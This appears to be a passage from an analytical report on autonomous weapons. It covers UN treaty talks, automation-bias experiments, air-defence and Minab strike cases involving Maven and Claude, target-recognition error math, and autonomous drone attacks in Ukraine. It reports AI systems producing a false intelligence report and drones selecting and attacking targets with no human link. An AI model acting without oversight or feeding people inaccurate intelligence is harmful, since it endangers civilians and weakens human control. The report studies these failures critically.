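The UN talks produced a two-year mandate to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group will also recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. In Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president, Julien Thöni, explained that participants settled on the word "develop" because some delegations had refused to accept "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

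Russia had set out its objections at a preparatory meeting in September. Its delegate saw no convincing argument for additional preventive bans or restrictions, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI, that such weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia deliberately dragged out the talks in November.

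The American position is similar in substance, although the diplomats said the American delegation was seeking consensus. A Pentagon spokesperson quoted by Dawn was not convinced that existing law is insufficient, and added that autonomous weapons might pose less risk to civilians than conventional ones. In September the American delegate accepted that human judgement and control help states apply the rules on attacks, but not that they are legal standards themselves. He also said that states have joined different treaties, so a measure one state needs to meet its obligations may not be necessary for another.

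Several other countries, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, preferred a non-binding text. But RBC-Ukraine reported that China was among the countries that supported a new protocol or were ready to. This does not show that China would accept a ban on weapons it intends to build. If it still defined the banned category as it did in 2018, it could support a treaty while giving up little.

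Treaty supporters accept that existing law applies, but Ireland argues that the CCW exists to explain how general rules work when technology changes. Austria warned in September that without new rules each country would develop its own interpretation of the law. Self-changing weapons show how this could happen. The law requires an attacker to anticipate a weapon's effects, but does not specify how much a model may change before earlier test results are no longer valid. One army might repeat its tests after every update and another once a year, and both could claim to comply.

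Supporters also reject the claim that the work needs more time. After the United States proposed a five-year process, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch answered that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months. By the end of the September session, 76 states wanted to move to negotiations. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW, more than half of the convention's members.

Any party to the CCW can block a decision, so a majority is not enough. States that wanted stronger rules on mines and cluster munitions eventually negotiated treaties outside it, without Russia or the United States. States could do the same for autonomous weapons, and the ICRC is already pointing to an October 2026 resolution in a UN General Assembly committee, in which 163 states called for negotiations. A treaty outside the CCW could clearly ban weapons that retrain themselves in combat, but it would not bind the states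 that stayed out.

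## Do people catch the machine's identification errors?

Human approval of each target protects civilians only if the person sometimes rejects a mistaken one. In identification experiments, the rate at which people followed bad advice ranged from about one time in twelve to two times in three. Differences in what people could check for themselves seem to explain part of this variation.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should cast doubt on it. It can cause errors of *commission*, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation, for example by approving a strike on a farm sprayer that the software has labelled a launcher. It can also cause errors of *omission*, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. The experiments closest to military identification measure only errors of commission, although errors of omission may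 matter more in a headquarters where people look mainly at what the software shows them.

### Identifying aircraft with advice

In the most relevant experiment, people try to tell a friendly aircraft from an enemy one. Participants learn three features (wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape) and practise on five pictures. They then see ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. After most answers they receive advice from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and may change their minds. The researchers decide at random whether the advice is right.

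Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn first ran this test in 2022, on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an AI, people with moderate knowledge and experience of AI relied on it most, changing their answer about 25% of the time, compared with 20% for those with the least and 16% for those with the most. Some of these changes corrected wrong answers.

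In May 2025, cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 of them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft against a guide, the modelled chance of following wrong AI advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

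Those rates somewhat understate how persuasive the advice was, because they include rounds in which people had already given the wrong answer and the advice confirmed it. The cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice should have been wrong in about 258 of them. If the cadets first answered as well as they had in practice, when they got 77% right, their first answer was correct in about 200 of those 258 rounds. They abandoned it in 20, or roughly 10%. The same calculation for the civilians gives about 35%.

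The civilians had more reason to take advice, because they got only 52% right when practicing, barely better than guessing, even without time pressure. The gap between the groups remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill alone probably does not explain it. But the two surveys were three years apart, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. Horowitz told Defense One (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

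Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that people distrust good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The 45% figure is doubtful. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have had AI advice of any kind. The researchers' count of 516 is close to that total, which suggests that they included rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, received matching advice and kept that answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

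### When people cannot check

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much more deference in a different kind of task. Participants saw eight grey images in turn, each for 0.65 seconds with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, they answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

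The robot gave random opinions over 12 rounds. It had warned participants at the start that it could be wrong, yet they reversed most of their identifications when it disagreed. In the first experiment, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in those rounds. In the second, it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants changed their minds in 65.1% of disagreements even when a plain machine gave its opinion in a text box.

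| Participants | Could they check the evidence? | Accuracy without advice | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 236 West Point cadets | Yes, against a guide | 77% in practice | 8.3% when AI advice was wrong |
| 702 young civilians | Yes, against a guide | 52% in practice | 18.2% when AI advice was wrong |
| 135 people in a laboratory | No, from memory only | 72.1% | 58.3% when the robot disagreed |
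| 423 people online | No, from memory only | 65.0% | 67.3% when the robot disagreed |

Trained reviewers would probably give in less often than the last two rows suggest. Participants had only a fleeting memory to rely on, rated their confidence in it at about 55 out of 100, and never found out whether they or the robot had been right. It is reasonable to defer to a partner who may have a better memory. Holbrook and colleagues stress that they did not try to model real military identification. Still, an officer who has ninety seconds to review a strike recommendation and no second source has little more to go on than the participants did.

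All these people also identified the target themselves before they heard any advice. An officer in a headquarters sees the machine's recommendation first and may never form a separate opinion, so the experiments could understate the problem there.

### An update can make experience misleading

People can learn when to trust an aid, especially if someone tells them how reliable it is. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested a combat identification aid that answered "friend" or "unknown", much as IFF equipment does. Participants relied on the "unknown" answer more appropriately when the researchers told them how often it was right.

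Users of real systems can learn similar patterns. Air Force Times reports that, according to Pentagon data published in 2024, the Maven targeting system was roughly 60% accurate, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures are too old to describe Maven today, but an analyst who knew them at the time could have spent most of their checking on identifications made in bad weather.

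A software update can make an analyst's knowledge of the software's weaknesses misleading. Suppose an analyst reviews 100 images, 20 of them taken in snow. The software mislabels eight of the snowy images and two of the others. The analyst has learned to distrust it in snow, so they examine those 20 images closely and catch all eight mistakes, but miss the other two. Engineers then retrain the model on snow, and it now mislabels only one snowy image but five of the others. The total falls from ten mistakes to six, but an analyst who still checks only the snowy images closely will miss five instead of two.

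After each update, an analyst needs time to relearn what mistakes the model makes. With five mistakes in 80 ordinary images, the analyst would have to check 36 of them closely to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Scaleout's chief executive hopes to release several versions of a model in a day, so the next version might arrive before the analyst has learned anything about the current one. In combat, the analyst may also never find out which labels were wrong.

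Making the software more accurate can make people less likely to catch its errors, even if it keeps making the same kinds of mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review which found that people make significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that is constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. In the earlier example, the reviewer catches three of the software's five errors and misses two. If an update cuts the errors to two, but the reviewer stops looking carefully and misses both, as many errors get through as before.

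No published experiment appears to have tested how people adjust to an updated aid in a military identification task, but the West Point results suggest one way it could go wrong. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" as when they read that testing was still under way (8.5% against 4.6%). The description made little difference to civilians. The advice was right or wrong at random, so the description had no bearing on its accuracy, but outside an experiment it is sensible to prefer a tested aid. That preference becomes dangerous if engineers replace a tested model and users still believe the old tests apply. Careful users could then be more likely to be misled than careless ones, because they pay attention to the description.

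### Air-defence crews

Crews in charge of air defences have made fatal identification errors both by discounting what their equipment showed and by believing it.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) presents this as a case of too little trust, in which the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. The US Navy's inquiry only partly supports this account. The sensors worked, and the recorded data showed an aircraft that was climbing and sending a code used by civil flights, but Aegis did not label it as an airliner. An operator wrongly linked it to a military code, which probably came from another aircraft, and others in the control room reported that it was descending towards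 the ship. The investigators thought that stress and a tendency to fit the data to the attack the crew expected had played a major part.

The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in March 2003 trusted the system's incorrect identification of the jet. According to the British inquiry, the radar tracked the Tornado, but the software classified it as a missile that homes in on radars because its criteria were too broad. The crew lacked data that might have corrected the error, since the Tornado's IFF had probably failed and the battery was working without the communications equipment that would have connected it to other units. Training also contributed to the crew's mistake, because Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. If they had held fire a little longer, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. Ten days later, Patriot software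 mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile, and the automatic engagement described earlier killed its pilot.

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after its crew mistook the jet for an incoming missile. Both aviators ejected and survived. Navy investigators reportedly found technical problems with the ship's picture of friendly aircraft, but judged that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available aboard. They also faulted the ship's lack of training with the rest of the carrier group and the crew's failure to challenge the decision forcefully.

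General advice to be more sceptical of the machine would have suited the Patriot crew but been wrong for the crew of the Vincennes. Crews need to know which output to doubt, and both crews had very little time to work that out.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The target was a building, whereas in the other cases people had to identify a moving object within seconds. The mistake had been in a database for years.

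American planners were using Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir that combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence. It also helps staff choose weapons, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said that people kept final authority over what to attack.

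The Pentagon has investigated the strike but does not appear to have released its report by early December. Officials have described the findings to reporters, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* and Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* retell those accounts in enough detail to separate the kinds of error:

| Source of error | What the accounts show | What remains unknown |
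|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Satellites had captured walls between the school and the neighbouring base by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings by 2018 | Which images planners looked at in 2026 |
| Data | An analyst noted the changes in 2019 in a system with no link to the main target database, which still listed a military site | Why later reviews of the building did not correct the entry |
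| Software | There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself | Whether AI proposed or ranked the school, and whether users could see how old the intelligence was |
| People | Some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to catch old or conflicting intelligence | Who checked this target, how, and for how long |

Accounts of AI's role in the Iran school strike have changed. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible and that outdated data may have caused the mistake. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* dismissed the early speculation about AI as wrong. Bloomberg later reported that investigators had listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, alongside flawed intelligence and old imagery. The Semafor and Bloomberg accounts are compatible if staff relied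 on working software for a check it was not doing. Cole and Wilkinson's claim that an algorithm identified the school as a target goes beyond what the later reporting supports.

Reports also conflict over whether software warned staff that intelligence was old. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) retells a CNN report in which three sources said that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence for the sake of "expediency", although the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts. But according to Zee News, staff expected Maven to identify old intelligence and it did not. If officials dismissed an alert, they overrode the machine when it was right, and the remedy might be to block approval until somebody has re-verified the target. If no alert appeared and staff took this to mean that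 the intelligence was current, they made an error of omission, and the remedy would be to build the missing check. Both accounts could be true if they describe different software or different people.

Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing suggests its software was at fault. It has since developed tools to recheck intelligence and flag information that could rule out a target. These tools could have caught the mistake at Minab only if they had been able to access the separate system where the analyst left the note, or recent images of the school.

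The pace also left less time for checks. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Maven also reduces the number of people involved. According to Kahn and colleagues, before the Iran war, twenty people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than two thousand from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Much of the work that disappeared was probably routine, but a smaller team is also less likely to include someone who knows the target area.

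An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had struck the site of a school, so the truth was not hard to discover. A second reviewer with the same target file would probably have approved the strike too, but someone with a recent picture of the building might not have.

People seem to have narrowly stopped another AI-related mistake in the same war. In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces began planning a response. The report was false, and AI had helped produce it. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) cite sources who described the incident as a close call.

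### What improves checking

Independent evidence seems to help people check the machine's identifications more than any other aid, though nobody has isolated its effect. People who could compare an aircraft with a guide followed bad advice far less often than people who had only their memory of an image, but the two groups of experiments differed in many other ways, including who took part. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs made people engage critically with the machine's output and verify it independently. Asking reviewers to record their own identification before they see the machine's would be a simple way to do this, though it would take extra time.

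Showing uncertainty helps people who know how to use it. The West Point cadets gave more weight to an adviser that had been tested more, while the comparable civilians hardly reacted. A display that adds "0.94, tested in snow" to a label might therefore improve one officer's judgement and have no effect on another's. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can even increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

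The evidence that training helps people catch errors is encouraging but indirect. The cadets' modelled rate of following wrong advice was less than half that of the civilians, and the 95% confidence intervals (4.4% to 12.1% and 15.0% to 21.3%) do not overlap. But the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, so the kind of person who becomes a cadet could explain the difference. Practice in making decisions under pressure could also explain it. Lessons about AI may not be the reason, because the researchers' index of AI knowledge and experience did not predict who would follow wrong advice. A direct test would train half of a group of serving soldiers and compare them with the rest, preferably using an aid that changes halfway through.

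The effect of time is the least certain. In the nine-country survey, people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds gave them less time and also had more hidden features. The accounts of Minab suggest that time matters a great deal when a proper check requires finding a new image or calling another office. Three more seconds to look at the same screen would probably help much less.

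Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets in a day and is wrong about 50 of them. Reviewers who followed bad advice as often as the cadets did would let about four mistakes through. They would let nine through at the civilians' rate and about 30 at the rate in Holbrook's experiments. These rates come from people who had formed their own view first. They don't apply to a mistake like the one at Minab, where the reviewers' information may have contained the same error as the software's.

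## How well do machines identify targets in combat?

Suppose that five of the 100 vehicles in the earlier circle of farmland are military, that the weapon may attack any military vehicle, and that its software recognises 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. On average it selects 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 military vehicles and 95 × 0.02 = 1.9 civilian ones, so 29% of its selections are wrong. If snow or unfamiliar terrain causes the software to flag 10% of civilian vehicles, it selects 9.5 of them on average, and two thirds of its selections are wrong.

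For M military and C civilian vehicles, a recognition rate r and a false-flag rate f,

share of selections that are wrong = fC / (fC + rM)

When civilian vehicles far outnumber military ones, the false-flag rate matters much more than the recognition rate, so a manufacturer that advertises only the recognition rate omits the more important figure. Software that recognised all five military vehicles would still be wrong in 28% of its selections, whereas lowering the false-flag rate from 2% to 1% would cut that share to 17%.

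The calculation treats every military vehicle as a lawful target and every civilian one as unlawful, which is false for a military ambulance or a farm truck full of shells. It gives every civilian vehicle the same risk of being misidentified, although a farm sprayer probably looks more like a launcher than a hatchback does. It also assumes the software classifies each vehicle only once. A circling weapon might classify the same car ten times, and if each attempt carried a separate 2% risk of error, the chance of at least one misidentification would be 18%. Repeated attempts on one car are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but probably still above 2%.

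A commander can change the result by narrowing the area or the target profile:

| Situation | False-flag rate | Real targets selected | Civilian vehicles selected | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole area: 5 military, 95 civilian | 2% | 4.75 | 1.9 | 29% |
| Whole area | 10% | 4.75 | 9.5 | 67% |
| Smaller area: 4 military, 16 civilian | 2% | 3.8 | 0.32 | 8% |
| Smaller area | 10% | 3.8 | 1.6 | 30% |
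| Whole area, profile covers only the 2 tanks | 0.1% | 1.9 | 0.095 | 5% |
| Whole area, profile covers only the 2 tanks | 2% | 1.9 | 1.9 | 50% |

The smaller area helps because the commander knows where the military vehicles are. Halving the area at random would leave the mix of civilian and military vehicles, and so the share of errors, about the same. The narrower profile helps only if fewer civilian vehicles resemble tanks than resemble military vehicles in general. If the system still wrongly flags 2% of civilian vehicles, narrowing the profile raises the share of errors, because the system flags fewer real targets but makes the same number of mistakes.

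### Recognition tests in new conditions

Published tests rarely report how often software wrongly flags civilian vehicles as targets. Most measure whether it can pick the right vehicle type from a fixed list, and many use conditions close to those of the training data.

High test scores can overstate how well a model recognizes vehicles in radar images. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) can image the ground through cloud and darkness, and for over 25 years its main test set has been MSTAR, which contains ten types of military vehicle. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) reports that more than half of studies of radar target recognition still rely on it. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) describes a modern network that scored 99.1% on MSTAR. When Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and retrained the network, it still scored 73.3%, compared with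 10% for guessing. The network could identify most vehicles from the surrounding ground because the training and test images share the same background.

A newer dataset, ATRNet-STAR, covers 40 models of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Shaya trained networks on two simple scenes and tested them on a factory, a town and woodland. In a separate experiment, the networks were trained on images from one downward viewing angle and tested on images from another.

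| Radar test on 40 civilian models (guessing gives 2.5%) | Accuracy in familiar conditions | Accuracy in new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| New scenes, full image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| New scenes, vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| New scenes, background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Viewing angle 15° away from training | 83–89% | 58% |
| Viewing angle 45° away from training | 83–89% | 26% |

Removing the background improved accuracy in new scenes, so the network had been relying on terrain, which misled it there. A larger model, already trained on about 180,000 radar images, scored only 16.8% in the new scenes. Besides changes in angle, *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists moving parts, partly hidden vehicles and jamming among the conditions a recognition system has to withstand.

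Shaya's results show that a score of 97% on familiar ground does little to predict the score on new ground. They don't show that a weapon would mistake three in four buses for tanks. Telling 40 civilian models apart is harder than telling tanks from buses, and MSTAR has no civilian class, so neither dataset measures the false-flag rate in the calculation above.

The software's confidence scores may not reveal its errors. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) tested radar detectors as the sea surface changed and found that they could still give wrong answers with high confidence. The paper proposes estimating the error rate without knowing the right answers, by comparing the overall pattern of the detector's outputs with the mix of labels in its training data. These estimates were much closer to the true error rate than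 those based on average confidence. The method might be less reliable over a battlefield, where the share of real targets can change overnight and create a mismatch that isn't caused by detector errors.

Camouflage makes vehicles harder to tell apart as well as harder to find. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) collected web photographs of seven types of military vehicle under camouflage, 93 with foliage and 141 with netting. Most were close-ups from ground level in which the vehicle was plainly visible, so the hard part was telling similar types apart. The seven include the Russian T-90 tank and the German Leopard 2, which Ukraine also uses, so misidentifying the type can mean confusing friend with enemy. Software working from a drone's distant view would also have to find the vehicle.

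Training software to look for hidden objects can create the opposite problem, where it detects objects that aren't there. In *Is There Really a Camouflaged Object?* (2026), two existing detectors for camouflaged objects of all kinds had false positive rates of 97.4% and 49.3% on images that contained none. These were not military systems, but a weapon spends most of a search looking at places with no target. A test in which every image contains a target cannot reveal this fault.

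Images from actual combat are scarce in public research. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which looks for systematic failures in recognising military vehicles, took its Ukrainian images from only three public videos. It also used images from field trials in France and Norway that simulated bad weather, camouflage and small, distant objects. Such trials are more demanding than a standard benchmark, but they don't include opponents whose survival depends on deceiving the camera.

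### Whether adapting the model restores accuracy

Adapting a model usually helps if there are good images from the new setting. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) studied drones that use infrared cameras to find vehicles in places missing from their training data. Training on artificial infrared images, made from ordinary colour photographs of the new place, recovered part of the lost accuracy. Training on real infrared images from the new place beat training on artificial ones by 16.7 points of mean average precision in one setting and 26.7 in the other. Even greyscale versions of the colour photographs worked well, which suggests that much of the problem was the unfamiliar scenery and viewpoint rather than how vehicles look in infrared. An army can photograph scenery before it sends any weapons, but real infrared images of enemy vehicles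 there are harder to get, so a unit may have to fly its first missions without them.

The accuracy a network loses by adapting depends on what the new images leave out. In another of Shaya's experiments, a network trained only on low-angle images of 40 models identified them from a steep angle with 22.4% accuracy. Shaya then gave the network steep-angle images of 30 of the models. Accuracy from that angle was 68.6% on those 30 but 9.0% on the other ten, which is worse than with no steep-angle images. The network identified 89.5% of the steep-angle images of those ten as one of the 30. Apparently it had learned that anything seen from a steep angle must be one of the 30.

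A military model could learn the same lesson if engineers trained it on winter images of enemy trucks and launchers but none of the local milk tankers. It would find more launchers in snow, but it might also be more likely to label a milk tanker as a launcher.

Drones in Ukraine could make the same mistake. A military expert told UNN that current AI finds the object that most closely matches an image in its memory and heads towards it. A system that worked exactly like that would always find a match, even in a field containing only tractors, unless its designers had set a minimum score. Shaya suggests a simple precaution for radar. Since the viewing angle is known, the system could compare it with the angles in the training images for each type of vehicle and pass the case to a human analyst when the gap is too large. This works only if the system can reach an analyst, and a weapon whose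 communications were jammed would have to hold its fire instead.

Adapting a detector to a new dataset can also worsen its performance on an old one, as Nguyen and colleagues found with their thermal drone detector. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that most research covers a single move from one setting to another, and that sequences of changes are still weakly benchmarked. There is decent evidence that one careful update can restore much of the accuracy a detector loses in a new setting, but hardly any about the effects of frequent, repeated updates.

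### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

The report that ten Ukrainian drones attacked without an operator comes from a New Scientist article of 10 June 2026, which the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) lists under its original title. New Scientist's source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the founder of the drone company Aero Center, who supplied the technology. He spoke at a press event that the Ukrainian embassy organised.

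In HuffPost Greece's retelling, Kokhanovskyy described a single test two years earlier, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine. Quadcopters flew three to five kilometres towards the front in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked them. The drones had no link to an operator and sent back no video. A military unit ran the test, and Kokhanovskyy did not oversee it.

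Afterwards the unit sent piloted drones to look, and they found what Kokhanovskyy described as a couple of soldiers and a truck. No recording shows the attack, so it is an inference that the autonomous drones killed the soldiers, though a reasonable one if nobody else was firing at that spot. As the claim has spread, some outlets have stated it with more certainty. The Ukrainian news site Glavcom writes of confirmed victims, although the same article explains that there is no video. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) is more careful and notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test.

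Even if every detail is right, the test shows almost nothing about how well the drones identified targets. Kokhanovskyy said that anything they found in the area would die. If so, the drones did not have to tell a soldier from a civilian or a Russian from a Ukrainian, because the people who chose the area had already decided that everyone in it was an enemy. If each hit took one drone, a couple of soldiers and a truck would account for only about three of the ten drones, and nobody has said what the others did.

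Ukraine does not seem to have repeated the experiment. According to Glavcom, Kokhanovskyy blamed the defence ministry's ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. Tom's Hardware cites an academic who concluded that the test must have shown that drones fight better with people in the loop. Without results, the academic's conclusion is a guess.

### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, publicly warned about the type of Russian drone that later killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. On 1 July 2026 he wrote on Facebook that a Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone, had struck a Ukrainian site while carrying only a camera and a computer, with no control antenna. His post, carried by RBC-Ukraine, said an earlier Russian drone, the V2U, had the same arrangement. The Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal later reported his warning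 that Russia was now using such drones on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia.

The fatal attack came on 6 July. Kramer (2026) described it in August in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Investigators who examined wreckage from this attack and others in the city reported finding cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas. Ukrainian officials said the computer in the fatal drone was not encrypted, so they could see terrain images used for navigation and code that showed which kinds of target it could recognise, such as propane tanks. Meduza's summary of the article, *NYT* (2026), adds that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals.

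From this, officials and experts inferred that people had sent the drone to a particular petrol station and that its software had then chosen the exact target, most likely the propane tanks. The missing antenna and the radio silence are strong evidence that nobody was steering it at the end. The computer alone is weaker evidence that the drone chose its own target, since a similar one could follow a target that an operator had picked or just help with navigation. The list of recognisable targets is the best evidence for that claim, but outsiders have only Ukrainian officials' word for what the code contained. The Times photographed the computers in two other drones, and Meduza points out that the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the fatal one.

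The drone crashed into a wall before reaching the tanks, and the explosion killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The immediate cause of their deaths therefore seems to have been a steering failure, not a misidentified target. Local air defence officials say that Russia has been aiming these drones at civilian objects such as fuel pumps and propane tanks, as well as at recruitment centres. If they are right, the software may have correctly recognised a propane tank, which would count as a success in a recognition accuracy score, and the error lay with the people who had made it a target.

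Neither case is evidence of a weapon learning in combat. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the Zaporizhzhia drone was a preprogrammed tool that had learned in virtual reality to track specific objects. No account of the ten quadcopters mentions any change to their model.

Kateryna Bondar, a former Ukrainian adviser now at CSIS, told Kramer in August that the Nvidia computer was the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. According to Defense Daily, she also said at a webinar on uncrewed systems that technology to let drones operate with little or no human intervention still fell short of its promise. That judgement is well informed, but it includes no error rate and cannot rule out individual autonomous attacks.

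### Why wartime error rates are scarce

Most figures from the war in Ukraine do not measure how accurately machines identify targets. The Decoder reports CSIS findings that AI guidance has raised drones' hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%, but a drone that strikes the wrong truck still counts as a hit. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that drones can recognise a target from an average of 1 kilometre away in combat and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions, but these distances do not show how often the drones identify targets correctly.

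Secrecy is the most obvious reason for the lack of better numbers. If an army published its software's error rate in fog or against camouflage netting, it would help the enemy decide when to move and what equipment to buy. Manufacturers have their own reasons to publish successes.

Many strikes also go unexamined, especially behind enemy lines. A piloted drone leaves video and has an operator who can answer questions. Small Wars Journal notes that weapons with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video feeds, which makes it hard to check afterwards whether an attack was lawful. If an army inspects 40 of its 100 autonomous strikes and finds that four hit civilian vehicles, it might report an error rate of 10%. The true rate could be anywhere from 4%, if the other 60 strikes were all correct, to 64%, if they were all wrong. The inspected strikes are unlikely to be typical, because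 nearby, quiet places are the easiest to inspect.

Even a complete record of strikes would omit the vehicles the weapon passed over. If it flies past a rocket launcher without recognising it, usually nobody finds out. Nobody counts the civilian vehicles it correctly ignores either, so nobody can calculate the false-flag rate. The strike record gives only the share of selections that were wrong, and very different software can produce similar shares. In the table at the start of this section, software with a 2% false-flag rate is wrong in 29% of its selections across the whole area, and software with a 10% rate is wrong in 30% of its selections in the smaller area. An army that had seen only the strikes could easily mistake the software with the 10% rate for the software with the 2% rate, then send it somewhere with more civilian traffic.

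Weapons could store images of what they rejected as well as what they attacked, but an explosion normally destroys the memory, and a drone without a communications link cannot transmit the images before it explodes. Much is known about the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia partly because some of them failed to explode.

### What a fair comparison with people would need

Supporters and critics both compare machines with people, but neither side can yet prove its case with combat data. The Pentagon's accuracy figures for Maven and human analysts are a rare public comparison, but they are old, and a single percentage does not distinguish missing a tank from mistaking a bus for one.

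Machines and people have to be compared under the same conditions. Armies will tend to send autonomous drones where jamming is worst and piloted ones where the link is good. Suppose that in difficult places the machine is wrong in 20% of strikes and people in 25%, and that in easy places the rates are 5% and 7.5%. The machine is better in both. But if it makes 80 of its 100 strikes in difficult places, while people make 80 of their 100 in easy ones, the totals are 17 wrong strikes for the machine and 11 for the people. Anyone comparing only the totals would wrongly conclude that people are safer. If armies used autonomous weapons only in easy places, such as empty deserts, the totals would be biased in the machine's favor.

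Engineers who test self-driving cars face a milder version of this problem. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) used a driving system's result on one day to estimate its performance on the next two, and the estimates were off by 4.21% and 6.49%. Adjusting for differences in traffic situations between days reduced the errors to about 0.63% and 0.97%. The adjustment relied on records of what the cars met on the road, including the times when nothing went wrong. Armies would need equivalent records, and the adjustment would still fail for conditions that only the machine or only the people had faced.

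How well machines compare with people also depends on the conditions those people work in. Experiments on human checking usually give a person a clear picture and a few seconds to look at it. In Ukraine, the alternative to the machine may be an exhausted pilot with a broken video signal, or an artillery crew who cannot see the target at all. Some experts told Kramer that future weapons should be required to carry AI because a shell falls without any check on what is underneath. That argument may well be right where the alternative is a shell, but it does not justify removing an operator who has a working link and could have looked at the target.

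An average error rate also doesn't show whether errors cluster. Ten pilots who each err 5% of the time will tend to make different mistakes, and one may warn the others. If ten drones run the same model and have the same average error rate, they may all be right for a month and then all attack the same kind of farm sprayer when it first snows. A comparison based on a month of dry weather would not reveal this.

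## Can a weapon that keeps changing be tested, reviewed and answered for?

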